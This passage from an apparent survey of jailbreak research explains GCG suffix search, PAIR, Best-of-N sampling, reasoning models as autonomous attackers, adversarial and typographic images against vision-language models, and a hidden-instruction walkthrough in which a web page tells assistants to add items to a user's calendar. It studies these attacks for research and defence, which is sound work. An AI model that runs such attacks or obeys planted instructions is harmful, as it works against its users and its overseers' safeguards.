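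In a test with DPO, the change lowered the average success rate across ten attacks and the plain request from 42.0% to 36.95%, while a helpfulness score fell slightly from 6.8 to 6.6. So the penalty contributes to the problem, but changing it this way removes little of the problem. The model was also a poor example of safety training, since even the improved version complied with 23.5% of harmful requests made without an attack.

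### Does a more capable model resist better?

Wei and colleagues claimed that larger models and more data would not solve either failure by themselves. They compared GPT-4 with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo on the curated requests:

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% |
| Role-play prompt with a staged rant | 97% | 50% |
| Hostile system prompt | 88% | 53% |
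| Base64 request and reply | 3% | 34% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted Base64 prompts only because it could not understand them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could understand them and often complied, so its new ability made it more vulnerable, as mismatched generalization predicts. But GPT-4 resisted the other three attacks better. OpenAI had also given it more effective safety training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training.

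Anil and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger models learned faster from the examples in the prompt and tended to need fewer of them before an attack succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading systems, has evidence from many more models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) reported an R² of 0.097 between models' scores on capability tests and their resistance to jailbreaks, so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. This supports the claim that scale alone is not a solution, but not the stronger suggestion in "Jailbroken" that scale may make matters worse, since a strong effect in either direction would have produced a higher R².

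The other main claim in "Jailbroken" is that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which Wei and colleagues call safety-capability parity. They argue that a filter that cannot read Base64 cannot tell whether a Base64 request is harmful. But a weak safeguard can still block everything it doesn't understand. This would stop the attack but also refuse some innocent users, so parity may be necessary for a system that is both safe and fully useful, but not for safety alone. The claim is also hard to test, because nobody has a way to measure how sophisticated a safeguard is. A written warning, which is about as simple as a safeguard can be, nearly stopped one long many-shot attack.

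Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, offer newer evidence that combined techniques get past defences against single ones. They report that success on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with a combination. They used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but their breakdown counts categories rather than prompts, and the percentages equal one and five out of seven. The result is consistent with mismatched generalization but adds little support for it, because it comes from one model and only seven categories. Shida and colleagues attribute the increase to an overload of the model's reasoning, but their comparisons only show which combinations worked.

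### How current models fare

The scores from 2023 describe models that have since been replaced. Developers now publish a system card describing the testing of each major model. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on one such card, Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on plain harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones on sensitive topics. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests over several turns about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did better still when the system prompt contained safety instructions. A month earlier, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 on similar tests.

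A high refusal rate on plain requests is weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks. In 2023, GPT-4 refused 94% of a curated set of requests in their plain form but complied with 94% of the same set under the best attack.

The UK AI Security Institute tests resistance more directly, by measuring how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies defines this as a method that consistently gets accurate, harmful information across the many exchanges a real project would need, not just a single bad reply. This standard is much stricter than the one in "Jailbroken". The institute has evaluated more than 30 leading models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

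The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, states that the time needed to jailbreak the best-protected systems rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

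These times are for whole systems, which often combine safety training with separate filters, so the improvement is weak evidence of how much safety training itself has advanced. The times also depend on the attackers' skill. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate engineering, and the differences between topics fit that explanation, since his team needed five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

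## Attack prompts found by automatic search

People found most early jailbreaks by trying different wordings. A program can also search for prompts, much as gradient methods search for pixel changes, and it can test hundreds of thousands of prompts for a single request.

### Why text is harder to search than pixels

An attacker can't adjust a prompt in tiny steps, the way a gradient method adjusts pixels, because there are no values between tokens. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along the gradient almost never lands on the list for a real token, and rounding to the nearest one can undo the progress.

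Testing every possible prompt is infeasible. Vicuna, an open chatbot used in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. There are about 640,000 ways to change even one token in such a string.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) got around this with an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the forbidden request unchanged and adds a 20-token suffix. GCG uses the gradient only to suggest promising token swaps in the suffix, then tests them on the model. The final suffix usually looks like gibberish.

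The algorithm looks for the suffix that minimises

loss = −log P(target opening | request + suffix)

The target opening is a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. A model that starts by agreeing tends to continue, a weakness that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. Zou and colleagues did not use a complete harmful answer as the target, because most requests have many possible answers and a suffix tuned to one would not help with other requests. They also avoided targeting the first word alone, since a suffix could produce it by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

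The search has five steps:

1. Start with an arbitrary suffix.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. This gives a rough estimate of how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss if it were put there.
3. Shortlist the 256 best-looking tokens for each position, or 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
4. Pick 512 of these swaps at random, run the model on each, and measure the actual loss.
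5. Keep the swap with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

Step 4 matters because the gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. Suppose the gradient predicts that one swap will lower the loss by 3 and another by 1. If tests show that the first actually raises the loss by 0.5 and the second lowers it by 0.4, the program keeps the second. Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds of 512 tests each, for a total of 256,000 tests.

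An older method, AutoPrompt, also uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, but each round it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG considers every position. This small difference had a large effect on results against the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives attack success rates for each target.

| Model | Method | Exact harmful string | Separate suffix for each request | One suffix, tested on 100 new requests |
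| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

For the last column, the researchers trained a single suffix on 25 requests by summing their losses and gradients. They began with one request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the requests so far, which gave better results than starting with all 25. They could also sum losses over several models, provided the models shared a vocabulary.

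### Do the suffixes transfer?

The algorithm needs a model's weights, but an attacker can build a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one, as with attacks on image classifiers. Zou and colleagues did this with 388 new requests on commercial models from 2023, which companies have since replaced.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
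| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

PaLM 2's figures are not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers checked eight of its replies and counted a success if any was harmful. The researchers suggest that the suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output. Transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too specialised to the models it was built on.

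Later work found that transfer is much less reliable than these results suggest. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Models trained on examples of good replies were highly vulnerable, while those trained on human preferences between replies were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with a suffix built directly on them.

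Llama-2-Chat belongs to the second group, so GCG's 56% success rate on it looks out of place. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG succeeded on only 2% of requests against the same model, with the same number of rounds and tests. That experiment used different requests and a stricter judge. The judge missed 47% of real jailbreaks in a separate check, but that miss rate would only lower 56% to about 30%. The rest of the gap must come from other factors, such as the choice of requests or the system prompt.

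### One language model rewriting prompts for another

Chao and colleagues compared GCG with their own method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which needs no gradients. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt intended to get a forbidden answer from another, the target. A third program scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new version. The target does not see earlier attempts.

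The search can revise one prompt many times or start from many different prompts. Chao and colleagues found that starting from many prompts worked better. They tested 100 requests with Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker. For each request, they used 30 separate starts with up to three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 queries, compared with about 256,000 for GCG.

| Target | Attack success rate per request | Average queries when successful |
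| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

The "twenty queries" in the title is a little low, since only the attacks on Vicuna and the three successful ones on Claude Instant averaged fewer than that. Even so, anyone with ordinary access to two chatbots could run this attack.

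PAIR's prompts are readable English, and they transferred better to some models than GCG's suffixes did. Of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro, compared with 4% on each for GCG. On GPT-3.5 the rates were similar, at 52% for PAIR and 57% for GCG. A persuasive argument probably depends less on a particular model's details than a string of gibberish does.

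### Sending the same request thousands of times

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used an even simpler method. Their program makes random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request and sends it, without using the results of earlier attempts to choose the changes. It repeats this until the model gives a harmful reply or the program has made N attempts.

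With 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, the attack broke 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 0.6% of the time. Most of the successes on the GPT and Claude models came within the first 100 attempts. On GPT-4o, those 100 attempts cost $9 and broke 50% of the requests. The same approach worked on spoken requests, with random changes to features such as speed and pitch.

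The random changes make the attack more successful than repetition alone. After 500 attempts, the success rate on three leading models was between 3.5 and 22 times as high as when the researchers sent the unaltered request 500 times. But no particular change works reliably. When the researchers resent a prompt that had worked, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues found that success rates roughly followed a power law:

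−log(attack success rate) = a·N^(−b)

The constant a sets how hard the model is to break at first, and b sets how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, which gives b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the left side of the formula by nearly half. The formula predicts a rate of about 88% after 100,000 attempts and 99% after about a billion.

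The success rate rises slowly with more attempts because some requests are much harder than others. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working on every request, 100 attempts would break 63% of them and 1,000 would break nearly all. In practice, early attempts break the easy requests, and each later attempt has a far smaller chance of breaking those that remain. Averaging over requests with many different chances can produce a power law, even though the success rate for each request follows an exponential curve.

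Using the formula and results from the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the success rate after 10,000 text attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though their predictions tended to be too low for the most vulnerable models. This accuracy doesn't justify extrapolating to a billion attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is clean. Other researchers had reported that success speeds up to an exponential after enough attempts, and the paper attributes this to the limited number of requests in the test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the chance that the model has still not complied with it shrinks exponentially with more attempts.

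More attempts help only if they differ. If the prompt stays the same and the model always picks its most likely next token, 10,000 attempts produce 10,000 identical replies. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report how many distinct replies they got for each request, as a fraction of the number of attempts.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR relied on detailed instructions and a judge to guide the attacker model. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in a private scratchpad before replying, can plan an attack with much less help. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four of them a system prompt instructing them to jailbreak another model, then left them to hold a ten-turn conversation with it. The whole conversation stayed in the target's context, so the attacker could start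 with harmless questions and escalate.

With nine targets and 70 harmful requests, this produced 2,520 conversations. Three language models rated the replies for harm from 0 to 5. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it scored 5, which required detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Hagendorff and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature Communications* in February 2026.

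Their headline success rate of 97.14% is easy to misread. It means that 68 of the 70 requests reached the top score at least once across all 36 pairings of attacker and target. Individual models varied enormously:

| Attacker | Requests with a top score against any target | Target | Requests with a top score from any attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | GPT-4o | 61.43% |
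| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

As an attacker, Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target or confused its role with the target's. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue after its attack had succeeded. The attackers used flattery or rapport-building in 84.75% of cases and an educational or research pretext in 68.56%, but most of their tactics came from the system prompt, so few were original.

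When the researchers put the requests directly to the targets, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of top scores, at 4.28%. The attacks made a large difference, but some of the increase probably comes from the extra chances alone, as in Best-of-N. In the main experiment, each target gave up to 40 replies per request, ten to each of four attackers, and a single bad reply was enough to count as a success.

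Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of reasoning models makes it easier to break the models before it. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence. Across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, more capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A developer who tests a new model with a weaker attacker may therefore overestimate its safety. However, a target's capability doesn't fully determine its resistance, since Llama 3.1 70B resisted Hagendorff's attackers much better than the newer DeepSeek-V3 did.

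AI systems can also improve the search algorithms themselves. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an algorithm designed by Claude reached an average loss of 1.85, compared with 4.43 for GCG.

### How to tell whether an attack worked

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of success rate: the average over all attempts, the share of requests broken by any of N attempts, and the share broken by any of several versions of an attack. Best-of-N uses the second measure, and the last row of Zou and colleagues' transfer results uses the third. Hagendorff and colleagues' figure of 97.14% combines these two more generous measures, since a request counted as broken if any attacker succeeded at any turn.

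Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Early tests of GCG often relied on a list of stock phrases, which included apologies and words such as "illegal". According to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an attack succeeded if the reply contained none of them. This rule counts complete nonsense as a success and a full set of instructions as a failure if it contains the word "illegal".

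Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that such scores could be misleading. One study had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the beginning of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

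They built a benchmark called StrongREJECT, with 313 forbidden requests and a new scoring method. Older sets had contained duplicates, questions nobody could answer, and requests that models would answer without any attack. To score a reply, a language model decides whether it is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

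score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 5 for how convincing it is scores (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875.

Souly and colleagues checked this against 1,361 replies that they paid five people to rate. In the table, average error is how far a judge's scores were, on average, above or below the human scores on a 0-to-1 scale. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the attacks matched the human ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

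| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 rating harm | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, using GPT-4o mini | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, using a small trained model | −0.023 | 0.900 |

The list of phrases exaggerated how well attacks worked, and it also tended to give higher scores to attacks that people rated as less effective. StrongREJECT's lead over HarmBench, however, is small, and HarmBench came from a different team.

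Souly and colleagues retested 37 jailbreaks using StrongREJECT, and most scored far below their published success rates. PAIR and a method in which one model persuades another were among the most effective. GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, perhaps because developers had trained newer models against them. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would still get a nearly perfect score on all three models.

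The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Automatic searches make a judge's mistakes more serious, because the search stops as soon as the judge reports a success. In a separate check, the judge used in the PAIR experiments wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies. If such errors were independent, 90 harmless replies would produce at least one false alarm 99.9% of the time. The errors clearly weren't independent, since Claude 2.1 scored 0%, but the risk grows with the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every reply their judge had flagged, though they still counted incomplete answers as successes if the information was relevant.

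### The jailbreak tax

A convincing answer can still be wrong, and few judges know enough about weapons to notice. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, through either a system prompt or extra training, and then jailbroke them. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the model's original accuracy that it loses:

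tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only questions that the model answered, so refusals do not lower it. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the school mathematics questions right. With PAIR, the tax, or relative drop in accuracy, was up to 91%, which would leave an accuracy of about 8%.

Other attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking and extra training to undo the refusals, largely preserved the model's accuracy. This shows that the refusal training had not damaged the model's ability. Across the eight attacks, there was no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. The loss was no smaller in larger models, and it did not consistently increase with harder questions.

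Nikolić and colleagues also tested jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusals. They reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which made the model refuse most of them. As a control, they reworded the same problems to be about harmless subjects such as unicorns. PAIR got answers to more than 99% of the dangerous-sounding versions, but jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26% compared with the harmless versions.

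Souly and colleagues had already seen signs of the same effect. They applied their 37 jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o, and to forbidden requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training. Neither model needed a jailbreak to answer, so any drop in answer quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower quality the most.

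The two studies seem to disagree about PAIR, which was among the best attacks in one but among those that reduced accuracy the most in the other. The type of question may explain this. Rewriting a mathematics problem can easily spoil it, because its one right answer depends on every number, whereas a general request for instructions can be reworded a lot and still ask for the same thing. If so, part of the tax comes from damage to the question rather than a loss of ability in the model.

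Jailbreaking may also reduce accuracy less in newer models. The title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) contradicts the conclusion of the earlier studies. Even in 2025, some attacks left accuracy almost intact, so a developer can't count on a jailbroken model giving bad answers.

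## Images that steer models which read both pictures and text

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. These vision-language models can describe a photograph or read a chart. An attacker can alter the picture instead of the prompt, and can do so in tiny steps, which is not possible with text.

### From pixels to word-like vectors

A vision-language model usually joins a vision encoder to a language model that was trained separately. The encoder, often a version of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, turns the picture into vectors, or lists of numbers. A small network called the projector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the picture's vectors and the vectors for the user's words as one sequence. In MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, a picture takes up the space of 32 tokens.

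Word vectors come from a fixed list, one for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose a toy model used only two numbers per vector, with "yes" at (1, 0) and "no" at (0, 1). Typed text could supply only those two points, but a picture could supply (0.40, 0.70), and a slight change to its pixels could move it to (0.41, 0.70). The attacker can compute a gradient from the model's next-token probabilities back to the pixels, then use projected gradient descent as on an image classifier, without having to round anything to a real word.

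### Attacks with full access

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* tested both routes on small open models. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first searched for up to 30 tokens of text that would make chatbots produce chosen toxic phrases. The better of two existing search methods succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, they built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, that brute force had already solved. The same method solved only 11% of these, so its failures on Vicuna were weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

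Carlini and colleagues started from images of random noise and ran up to 500 steps of projected gradient descent to make the model more likely to open its reply with a toxic phrase. The attack worked every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. LLaVA needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.86, while the others needed 2.5 to 3.9. That is only three to five times as much, although the paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would also break models through text, and greedy coordinate gradient soon did.

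Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, wanted one image that would weaken refusals to many requests. They collected 66 derogatory sentences y₁ to y₆₆ and looked for the image x that minimises

sum over i of −log P(yᵢ | x)

The search used no requests. Afterwards they paired the image with 40 harmful requests, collected ten replies to each from MiniGPT-4, and read them all themselves. The table gives the percentage of replies that complied.

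| Input added to the request | Attacks on groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary picture of a panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Panda altered within ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimised image, no limit on changes | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

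The text search took about 12 times as much computation as the image search and did worse in every category. But MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it complied with half the requests about violence when shown an ordinary picture of a panda. The last column is also unreliable, because its percentages are consistent with a set of only three requests.

The 66 sentences were insults, yet the image also made the model more likely to give instructions for murder. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by adjusting its input rather than its weights. In their account, the sentences served as examples of a generally harmful way of replying, and the image made the model reply that way. MiniGPT-4's design may have helped the attack. Its developers added vision without changing Vicuna's weights, so the model's refusals came from training on text alone.

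Optimised images can also change what a model does. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes work by Fu and colleagues in 2023 on models that can operate other software. An altered picture made such a model use a tool, for example a calendar, when the user had not asked it to.

### Why jailbreak images rarely worked on other models

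All these attacks used the target's own gradients. Qi and colleagues also tested their images on models other than the ones used to make them, and the share of toxic replies rose. An image made using MiniGPT-4 raised the share from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which contains the same language model, and from 9.2% to 17.9% on a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2. These figures are for the most successful of several images, and they measure rude or threatening language, which is easier to produce than a useful answer to a forbidden request.

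A much larger test found almost no transfer of full jailbreaks. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models. They could jailbreak any model they attacked in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. But the resulting images had little or no effect on other models, even ones with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The researchers then optimised one image against eight models at once. This took no longer than attacking a single model, and the image worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

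The exceptions were models closely related to the attacked one. Three had the same starting weights and training data, plus some extra training data. On these, a score for harmful and helpful replies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Using eight such closely related models, Schaeffer and colleagues could usually make an image that worked almost as well on a ninth. An outsider attacking a commercial model is unlikely to have eight near-copies of it.

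They suggest that an image gives the search too much freedom. There are about 10^100 possible 20-token suffixes but about 10^1,900,000 possible images of the size they used, so the search can find an image that exploits the peculiarities of all eight models without finding a weakness they share with a ninth.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the images fail to transfer because an image acts like a change to the language model's internal values. Their experiments on image classifiers had shown that such changes rarely transfer. They also took 16 of the open vision-language models from the same family, built text suffixes using two models at a time, and tested the suffixes on the other 14 without any picture. Success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model, so these models could share weaknesses to text attacks.

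A suffix takes a different route and also leaves the search less freedom, so that comparison can't separate the two explanations. One result from Schaeffer and colleagues favours the explanation based on the route. They compared two models that had the same starting weights, but one had an extra training stage for the projector alone. Images built on the first model did not work on the second.

### Later images that did transfer

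*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* tested the effect of restricting the search. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly shifted, rotated and resized the image during the search, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded replies close in meaning to the target instead of requiring its exact words. They built one image using a single open model, Qwen2-VL, and used that image for every request. They also added wording to their prompts that asked for a list of steps and specified how the reply should begin.

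The table gives the attack success rate per request on a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Request alone | With extra wording | With extra wording and image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL (used to build the image) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

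The image made a large difference on three of the four models it had not been built on. On the fourth, LLaVA-1.6, nearly all the success came from the wording. Without the random changes and the smoothness penalty, average success on the four models fell from 57.6% to 29.9%, not far above the 25.5% reported for the wording alone. This supports the idea that too much freedom was part of the problem. It also shows that attacks can transfer between quite different open models, though results from an older method confirm that this had been rare. That method succeeded on 70% of requests on Qwen2-VL but averaged about 5% on the other models.

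Results on closed models were weaker. Cui and colleagues tried three small commercial ones and left out the most harmful requests.

| Closed model | Request alone | With the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |

The average rose from 20% to 32%, but some of the increase may come from the wording, which the researchers did not test separately here. The percentages suggest a set of about 50 requests, in which case Claude's increase amounts to five replies. Among open models of different sizes, the attack was generally less effective on larger ones. So the 2024 finding no longer holds for small open models, but these results are poor evidence that one image could jailbreak a leading commercial system.

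### Making a closed model see a different picture

Attackers have done much better at making a closed model describe something that isn't in the picture. In 2023, an attack of this kind succeeded 22% of the time on Google's chatbot Bard. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, three of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

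The attacker starts with one picture, chooses a second whose content the model should report, and uses several public versions of CLIP as stand-ins for the target's vision encoder. Each step of the search crops a random part of the first picture, enlarges it to full size, and changes the pixels to increase

average over j of cos( fⱼ(crop of altered picture), fⱼ(target picture) )

Here fⱼ is the vector that the j-th encoder produces, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The change to each pixel must stay within a limit.

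Cropping matters because it forces each region to carry recognisable details of the target. When Li and colleagues compared whole pictures instead, the vectors matched better but the attack transferred worse. When earlier methods failed, commercial models had often described the picture as "blurry" or "abstract", as if the disturbance was detectable but its content was not recognisable.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, a 2026 follow-up, tested an improved version of the attack on GPT-5, Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When changes were limited to 16 brightness steps, people judged about 32% of the altered images to have been tampered with. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that can zoom in on parts of a picture, sometimes inspected the altered area and described it as odd, but still gave an answer close to the target. In *Where Can We Fool the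 Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) propose choosing which regions to alter by questioning a model about the picture, which requires no gradients from that model.

These attacks make a model misdescribe a picture, for example by calling a dog a boat. Unlike a jailbreak, they don't have to overcome a refusal, because describing the picture is still the model's normal task. This difference may also explain why they transfer between models so much better than jailbreaks do. Separately trained vision encoders have to represent boats in roughly similar ways, but the same unusual vectors need not cause two language models to misbehave.

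### Words written in the picture

Cui and colleagues noticed that their more transferable images contained shapes resembling letters. They suggest that these shapes work across models because developers train many vision-language models to read text in pictures. An attacker can exploit the same ability without optimisation by writing words in the image.

FigStep, a method by Gong and colleagues, draws a forbidden request into the picture as the heading of an unfinished list. The typed prompt only asks the model to complete the list, so it looks harmless by itself. Cui and colleagues compared FigStep with their own attack, which uses an optimised image, on five open models. They used a set of requests that these models often answered even without an attack. The average success rate was 40.6% for the typed request alone, 66.5% for FigStep and 71.1% for the optimised image. FigStep had the highest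 success rate on two of the five models, but on LLaVA-1.6 it did worse than the typed request alone. FigStep needs a new picture for every request, but anyone with a drawing program can make one.

Jain and colleagues note that safety training is usually strongest for text, which leaves other kinds of input less protected. This is an example of what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization.

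Written words can also act as a false label. If someone sticks the word "water" on a bottle of bleach, a model may identify the contents as water despite how the bottle looks. Jain and colleagues' survey cites a 2024 study by Qraitem and colleagues in which vision-language models produced misleading text that then fooled the models themselves. An attacker can therefore use a model to choose the words. The survey also describes 2025 work by Cao and colleagues on visual triggers that fit naturally into a scene and still work in the physical world.

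The same weakness matters for robots and vehicles that use a vision-language model to decide what to do. A sign placed in front of the camera could give a false label, such as "safe landing area", or a command, such as "turn left". Any model that can read an ordinary sign can read this one, so the attack, unlike an adversarial patch, would not depend on exact colours or the peculiarities of one network. It would still fail if the camera could not make out the words, the model ignored them, or another part of the system overruled the model. Developers can't simply train the model to ignore all written words, because a robot that works among people has to obey some signs.

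## Hidden instructions in material that a model reads

Many language models now work as agents, which can use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a calendar, and their work requires them to read text written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in that text, hoping the model will follow them. A command on a web page can reach a chatbot in much the same way that a command on a sign can reach a robot through its camera.

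### From planted text to unwanted action

Suppose a woman asks her assistant when the local museum opens on Sunday. Someone has added a line to the museum's website, in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to put "buy a pineapple" in their user's calendar. The attack works like this:

1. The application sends the model its system prompt, a list of tools and the woman's question.
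2. The model replies with a request to open the museum's page.
3. The application fetches the page and adds its text, including the white line, to everything the model has received so far.
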